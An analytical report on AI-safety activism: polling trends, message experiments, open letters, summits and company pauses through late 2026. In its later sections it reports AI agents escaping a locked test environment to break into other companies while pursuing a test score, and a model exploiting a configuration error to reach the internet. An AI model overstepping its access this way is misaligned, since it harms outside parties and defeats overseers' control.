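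Suppose a surge in activism has a probability of 0.6 if AI safety is gaining ground and 0.5 if it is not. Someone who thought progress was 50% likely would, after seeing a surge, raise that to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%. If the probabilities are instead 0.5 and 0.7, because frightened people protest more than hopeful ones, the estimate falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or 42%. These numbers are invented for illustration, as is the last row of the table, which shows what strong evidence would look like.

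| Probability of a surge if safety is gaining ground | Probability of a surge if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in progress after a surge | Belief in progress if no surge comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 42% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

A surge is good news only to someone who believes the top row is closer to the truth than the middle one. The sociological evidence gives little reason to be confident of that, since civil rights activists mobilised when politics opened up and peace activists mobilised when it closed. Someone who thought the two rows equally likely would average them, giving a surge a probability of 0.55 if there is progress and 0.6 if there isn't. Their belief in progress would end up at 48%, almost where it started.

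More surges would not strengthen the evidence much either. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, it would take about twelve independent surges to raise a probability from 50% to 90%. Real surges aren't independent, because each one leaves behind a mailing list and trained organisers that make the next one easier.

Treating the protests as evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. Hubinger is in charge of alignment science at a leading AI company, so his remark that it has no plan yet is bad news about safety. Most of the people who marched after reading the remark knew nothing more than what they had read, so anyone who has already taken it into account should learn very little about safety from the size of the crowd.

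### Stronger campaigns and quieter ones

Growth makes a campaign stronger even if money and staff explain all of it. A group with Irreplaceable's reach can phone legislators, brief journalists and react quickly when a bill appears, whereas a dozen volunteers can do much less of this. So growth from new resources raises the chance that activists will influence the later steps towards safer AI. How much it raises that chance depends on their opponents, who may be gaining resources faster.

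McCarthy and Zald also expected movements to receive more resources when their sympathisers had more wealth to spare. The AI boom has made many people rich, including some who worry about what they are building. If those people donate part of their wealth to campaign groups, the growth of AI companies will increase both activism and the danger from AI, since larger companies can train more capable models.

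A fall in activism doesn't necessarily mean failure, either. By the arithmetic in the table, someone who sees surges mainly as a sign of alarm should find a quiet year reassuring. Meyer's review offers some support for this. Visible activism against nuclear weapons was least likely when the president openly embraced the activists' aims and the White House welcomed them in. Charles Tilly, one of the founders of political opportunity theory, argued that few members of a group protest when they have routine access to the authorities, since access is an easier and more direct way to get results. A movement can therefore go quiet because it has won, but also after winning very little, as the Dutch antinuclear movement did when the government merely postponed its decision.

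Public interest may fade without any victory. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" that most major domestic problems in the United States seemed to go through. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event makes the public notice the problem and feel suddenly confident that society can solve it. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Attention moves to a newer issue while the old one remains largely unsolved.

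Downs did think that the agencies and programmes governments create while the public is paying attention usually survive afterwards. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this with 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Activity in a policy area usually peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the five areas where they compared the years before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. In welfare, for example, they counted 7 changes in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s. These counts show that government stayed active, but they don't measure results such as whether poverty fell.

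AI only partly matches the kind of problem Downs had in mind. Many people benefit from it, so a pause would require the sort of sacrifice that tends to put the public off. But Downs expected attention to fade from problems that affect a minority and have stopped being exciting. Extinction would affect everyone, and developers release new models often enough to give people fresh reasons for alarm. Activism on AI risk could therefore last longer than Downs's cycle suggests, especially if the systems keep getting more frightening.

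## Has public opinion moved with activism?

Public opinion on AI has mostly not moved in step with activism. Americans became much more worried about AI in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was protesting. In the longest-running series of polls, worry has barely changed since, although protests have grown from two people to several hundred. Most Americans now agree with much of what campaigners ask for, but few count AI among the issues that matter most to them.

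### A jump in 2023, then a flat line

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. They can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned:

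| Age | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Summer 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The figure for all adults rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small rise over the last year could easily be chance. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question was worded differently and began by explaining what AI programs do. The change in wording makes little difference here, because the answers in 2021 and 2022 were almost the same.

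Activism, in the form of open letters, may have contributed to the jump. The letter asking for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both came between Pew's two surveys, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and Pew's figures can't separate the two causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at internet searches and found that very few people searched for "AI extinction" despite the publicity. The letters may have made people uneasy, but few seem to have become curious about the argument.

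The later protests are harder to credit with raising concern about AI. Pew did its latest survey four months after the first sizeable march in London, and Americans were about as concerned as they had been in 2023. The survey was too early to measure any effect of the surge in September 2026.

Other polls have shown larger changes in opinion, but these did not coincide with the growth in protests. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. That summer, a PauseAI protest in London still drew only a few dozen people. YouGov (2026) found that the share was 46% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026, after marches in London and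 San Francisco.

### Young adults and jobs

Overall concern about AI stayed flat in Pew's surveys, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The older group was 17 points more likely to be concerned in 2023, but by 2026 the younger group was 8 points more likely to be.

The rise among young adults is probably real, because Gallup found it too. In its polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The fall among people aged 50 to 64 is less certain. Gallup reported that negative views had grown in every age group over the last year, but Pew's figure for this group fell five points.

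Fear for jobs has grown along with young people's concern. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used a similar question without the 20-year period and recorded a steeper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

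People are much less afraid for their own jobs. In July 2023, YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned that AI might eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay. The figure was still 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. Perhaps workers think of AI as a threat to other people's jobs, or to their children's.

Pew's survey answers are an ambiguous measure of support for AI safety because people can be more concerned than excited about AI for different reasons. A 24-year-old who can't find a first job in accounting and one who fears extinction could both give that answer, but the first might be satisfied with retraining grants.

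### Fear of extinction

The best repeated question about extinction comes from YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race". YouGov first asked a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November. The marketing news site MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and the 2025 figures come from the YouGov article that tracked expected harm to society.

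| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by 10 points during the first year and a half of organised campaigning, then rose by 6 between March and June 2025. The rise may be partly noise. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is nearly 6 points, about the size of the rise.

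The April 2023 figure may also have been a little high, because YouGov asked about the proposed pause before asking about extinction, which could have made people more worried. To address this, YouGov later ran a version that first asked how likely AI was to end humanity and listed AI with eight other possible causes.

The standard wording also mixes up how likely people think extinction is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably answer "very concerned".

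By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% three years later. If a quarter of adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add about 5 points to the national figure, even if nobody else changed their mind.

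Protest alone doesn't explain that pattern well, since conservatives could see the same marches and read the same warnings. Party politics may explain more of it, because President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and some conservatives may be following him. But while Gallup found that Republicans were the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, their trust also fell the most over the last year, from 41% to 35%.

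A widely repeated claim is that the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were right, campaigners would be losing the argument badly. I don't think the claim can be taken at face value, because Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the foundation's 2025 research as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60%. They also say that Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025. A single round of interviews can't show a two-year fall, so the 67% presumably came from an earlier poll, perhaps with a different question. Concern in YouGov's series on extinction did fall over roughly the same period, but by much less than half.

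### The polls of autumn 2026

Two polls published after the warnings of September 2026 found widespread concern about AI in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

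On 8 October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought its speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

Pew's 52% from June and Quinnipiac's 73% come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that concern rose sharply over the summer. Pew asked about feelings and daily life, while Quinnipiac asked about human survival. Pew also offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people chose. Many of them would presumably have picked "somewhat concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll.

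Comparing Quinnipiac's poll with YouGov's extinction question is no more reliable, because people can think something "could potentially threaten" human survival without expecting it to end the human race.

Even nearly identical questions give different results. YouGov (2026) found in May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Treated as a series, that poll and the October one would show concern falling by seven points during the busiest months of activism so far. They would also show the gap between the parties widening sharply. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast", while in October about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans did. Some of that widening may be real. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans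 considered the risks of AI very serious.

A better way to look for an effect of the September surge is to compare polls by the same pollster. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the protests that followed happened between the two polls, but the answers barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. The surge may still have changed what people think about extinction, which this question doesn't cover.

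Some opinions also had little room to move, because most Americans already supported regulating AI without a march to persuade them. YouGov found in the spring that 75% wanted more regulation and only 4% wanted less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### Other countries

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and most of what exists is American. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the number of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly after six years of tracking. This rise came at about the same time as the jump in Pew's data, when Britain had seen only a few tiny protests.

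More recent British figures don't form a trend. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April, two months after the first big London march. It found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

Comparisons between countries offer very weak evidence that protests drive concern about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. This loosely fits the idea that countries with the most visible protests are the most concerned. But the United States is also home to the companies that build most frontier AI, and Americans hear about them constantly, which could also explain their concern.

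### Agreement is not priority

Campaigners have made the least progress in getting voters to treat AI as a priority. The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of that 6% thought extinction likely, at least three quarters of the people who held that view did not put AI in their top two.

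This may be because people doubt that their vote can affect AI, or because they had never thought about the question before a pollster asked. Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar result from Seismic's survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When interviewers didn't prompt them, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which can give a very different impression. But respondents could give that answer about any number of goals, whereas people limited to a list of two have to leave things out. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and the economy.

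Voters had few chances to act on such concerns in the midterm elections of November 2026. Just before the elections, the Associated Press found that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better. Data centres were prominent in some major races, but most of their opponents have local complaints, so a candidate who won votes by promising to block one would have learned very little about what voters think of AI safety.

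The salience of an issue can rise quickly, though. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until the court did it in 2022. Majority support for AI regulation may likewise have little effect on elections until something goes badly wrong. If so, campaigners who build organisations now may be preparing for that moment in a way no current poll would detect. The comparison doesn't settle whether high agreement with low salience is enough to produce binding rules.

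### What makes people willing to act?

If people commonly fear extinction but rarely treat it as a priority, campaigners might mobilise more of them by talking about other harms. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested this in a randomised trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On its index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored highest, at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

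The index compares messages, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Social Change Lab planned eight groups of participants in its funding proposal. If it kept to that, each group had about 430 people, which is enough to distinguish the highest-ranked messages from the lowest, but maybe not two messages ranked next to each other in the middle. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which takes more commitment than answering a survey question but much less than joining a march.

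Trippenbach and colleagues got a similar result when they tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers offer three reasons for this: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

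One objection is that the campaigns against nuclear weapons drew huge crowds by talking about the end of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear war, everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many people remembered bombed cities themselves, while AI has no equivalent. I find that fairly convincing, although it suggests that fear of extinction could become a much stronger motive after a serious accident.

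The experiments can be right even though a warning about extinction brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of supporters within days in September. Britain has about 55 million adults, so even 99,000 new supporters would be fewer than 1 in 500, and a trial with 3,467 participants would include about six of them. A message can have little effect on almost everyone and still add many people to a campaign's mailing list, which is also why activism can surge without a change in the polls.

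The messenger also differs. The people who joined in September had heard the warning from someone who had just left Anthropic over the same concern, whereas participants in an experiment read a few paragraphs from a stranger.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the movement argue that when campaigners talk about extinction, people stop paying attention to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If these critics are right, more activism on AI risk could leave people less protected from those harms.

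*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, most of them American. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, or how likely and how serious those harms were.

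The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. Whatever people had read, they thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

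One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so one would expect three or four results to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

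So ordinary readers can apparently worry about both. But the experiments measured only immediate reactions to a few headlines, and critics are often more worried about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutional agendas, money and expertise. A summit has a limited number of sessions, so time spent on one topic can leave less for another.

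The evidence on institutions is mixed. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Nobody knows whether such groups would have received more if the open letters had never appeared.

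*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests that whether talk of extinction distracts from current harms depends on how people talk about it. It accepts that they could cause some distraction if they speak very abstractly, discuss only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms. A technology executive who resists regulation while offering self-regulation could also distract from those harms. Most of the marches described earlier were different, since people worried about extinction walked beside illustrators complaining about copyright.

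## What followed the open letters and the protesters' demands?

Company heads and some politicians now accept much of what campaigners on AI risk say, but no open letter's main demand has been met. The clearest gains came in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety and both Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test AI models. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training, but it attributed both pauses to security problems.

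Gamson's two measures, acceptance and new advantages, give very different scores for the main demands:

| Demand | Acceptance | New advantages by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months (March 2023) | Some: politicians took up the worry but not the pause | None on the pause itself |
| Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (May 2023) | High in 2023, lower by 2025 | A summit and two institutes, with an unclear share of the credit |
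| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees (October 2025) | Little from governments, some from OpenAI's leaders | None |
| Promise to stop if the other leading developers stop (March 2026) | High: several company leaders favour a joint slowdown | Proposals, but no promise |
| Develop tools for slowing frontier AI (July 2026) | High in the companies, low in the White House | Two companies have published a measure of their progress |

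### A six-month pause

The first big letter came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

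The pause requested in the open letter would have required very few companies to act. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. Even so, six months later no leading developer had announced a pause. Google had said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk had launched xAI in July.

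OpenAI came closest to complying. Sam Altman told US senators in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he also argued that safety standards mattered more than a pause, and nobody outside OpenAI could check what it was training. The wait before GPT-5 looks more like a gap in OpenAI's schedule than a response to the letter.

The request is now long out of date. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. The letter also asked for smaller things, such as new regulators, audits, liability for harm, tracking of large computing clusters and public money for technical safety research. Governments have since acted on several of these, but so many other people were asking for them that it is hard to say how much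 the letter contributed.

In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law published a reply to the open letter calling for a pause. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit, but they did not ask for a pause. Few documents tie an official request to an open letter this directly.

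### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many leading scientists. Signing committed them to little, because the statement had no addressee and contained no specific demands.

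The sentence was also easy to agree with, and von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament in September. On 1 and 2 November, governments from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there, and the United States announced its own that week. The institutes were a real gain for people worried about AI because they gave governments their own staff to test models for dangerous abilities.

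The statement may have made the summit easier to justify without being the reason for it. The best argument that it helped is the timing, since Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement came out. But Sunak had already met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, and their joint communiqué mentioned existential threats. He also announced the summit on a visit to Washington, and governments don't usually arrange that sort of thing in a week.

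The British institute also grew out of a taskforce that predated all of the letters. Ministers first announced it on 13 March 2023, nine days before the pause letter, mainly to build up Britain's own AI capability. The letters may have encouraged the taskforce's turn towards safety that summer, but they can't explain why it was created.

Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that fake images of Biden and voice-cloning technology had made an impression on the president. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about. One aide's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials hear about AI from many places.

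If the letters did move ministers in 2023, they probably did so as expert testimony, because there was hardly any public pressure at the time. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the letters and the summit, and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to AI. They also cite research that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public gives little weight. A prime minister who reads that the heads of three AI companies fear extinction has a reason to act even if nobody is protesting. That is encouraging for people who write open letters, but it is little evidence of what a larger protest would have achieved.

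### From safety to "action"

The AI summits continued, but safety became less of a priority. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit", and US Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone suggests several possible reasons for the shift, including changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

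Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with censorship and regulation. Both bodies continued to test models, so campaigners kept part of what they had gained. But they were unable to prevent these changes, even though AI risk had far more organised campaigners in 2025 than in early 2023.

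A new model brought the Trump administration back to the subject. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this jolted the administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress works the same way: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

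Campaigners could still affect what governments do when political interest picks up again. Whittlestone recommended drafting policies in advance for that moment, and expected that an AI incident might bring it about. This work would contribute to the new policy, but the timing of events would make that hard to see, because the incident would come right before the policy and the campaigners' work years earlier.

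### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify who should impose the ban, though presumably only governments could.

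Its first signatories included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the count has since reached 134,015, over four times the pause letter's total.

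The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the sentence about extinction, did not sign this petition, which would have committed them to opposing something their companies were trying to build. Six months later, in April 2026, no government had adopted the prohibition, and none has since. Although the petition's support quadrupled, it has evidently done no better than the last one.

### The staff letter of July 2026

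The most important letter of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 people who work at AI companies published in late July. A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

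The signatories were worried about automated AI development, where AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. In the letter, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

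The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

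OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so this was not simply staff putting pressure on their bosses. The letter made its request to Washington and demanded nothing of the companies, which made it much easier for a chief executive to sign. Earlier that year, almost a thousand people had signed a staff letter urging their own employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

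Politicians who already wanted action quickly used the July letter. On 10 August, the independent senator Bernie Sanders cited it when he asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause development. He described it as a call for "a pause button", which goes further than the text does. In a letter published on 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up an agreed framework for slowing down, and to keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

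By early December, the letter had been out for just over four months. The White House, to which it was addressed, has shown little interest in slowing AI. In September, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", although companies signed voluntary commitments with him two weeks later. The companies themselves have so far done most of the work on tools for a slowdown.

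### Why did OpenAI pause?

In March 2026, the marchers in San Francisco asked company heads to commit to a conditional pause. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The call was close to what the marchers wanted and came less than three months after they had stood outside Anthropic's headquarters, but the company gave a different reason for it. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and the company warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The mechanism would make a joint pause possible but would not commit Anthropic to taking part in one.

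OpenAI went further and stopped some work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests. Its new system for monitoring models added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this cost on to customers.

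OpenAI named two causes, the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. It did not mention protesters. That omission alone proves very little, because a company has an obvious reason not to encourage more protests by crediting them. The changes OpenAI made are better evidence. It isolated its test environments, restricted internet access and expanded monitoring, all of which address the Hugging Face incident directly. These measures would hardly satisfy someone who wants development to stop until researchers can control powerful AI.

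OpenAI announced the pause eight days after Sanders's letter, but at least some of the work had stopped before he wrote, so the timing does not show that the letter caused the pause. Axios had reported on 30 July that, by Altman's account, the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. Sanders (2026) quoted the companies' own promises, including OpenAI's promise in 2025 to "halt further development" at a critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. But OpenAI had already concluded on 7 August, three days before the letter, that Astra might be at the critical level.

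OpenAI only partly kept its promise. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, while many other jobs waited for better security.

If the open letters of 2023 helped bring about the Bletchley summit, they may also have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Before the summit, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced the team behind its safety framework that same week. Almost three years later, OpenAI cited a threshold in that framework as one of its two reasons for slowing down. Each step is plausible, but OpenAI might well have written a framework without the summit, and the break-in would have been a good reason to stop even without a framework.

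The new precautions did not prevent another failure. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Public pressure was higher than in August, since tens of thousands of people had just signed up to campaign against frontier AI, but the pause again followed a specific fault. Training resumed with new safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

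The two pauses were also unilateral. OpenAI stopped without waiting for anyone else, which is more than a conditional pause requires, but it stopped only until its repairs were finished. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 8 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on standards, with or without government support, and to push for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

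On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the more specific proposal that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the reason is to keep people in charge. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

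In 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would take "something like a global surveillance regime". Altman and Brockman now accept that not building it could be the right choice. Campaigners can fairly say that the two men have accepted an argument they had been making for years, although the summer's break-ins and OpenAI's own research had given the men other reasons to change their minds. Altman and Brockman haven't accepted a ban, since they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

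Their proposal also lacks the details that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't set the first limit, specify who would check that companies obeyed, or explain what would happen if a company disobeyed.

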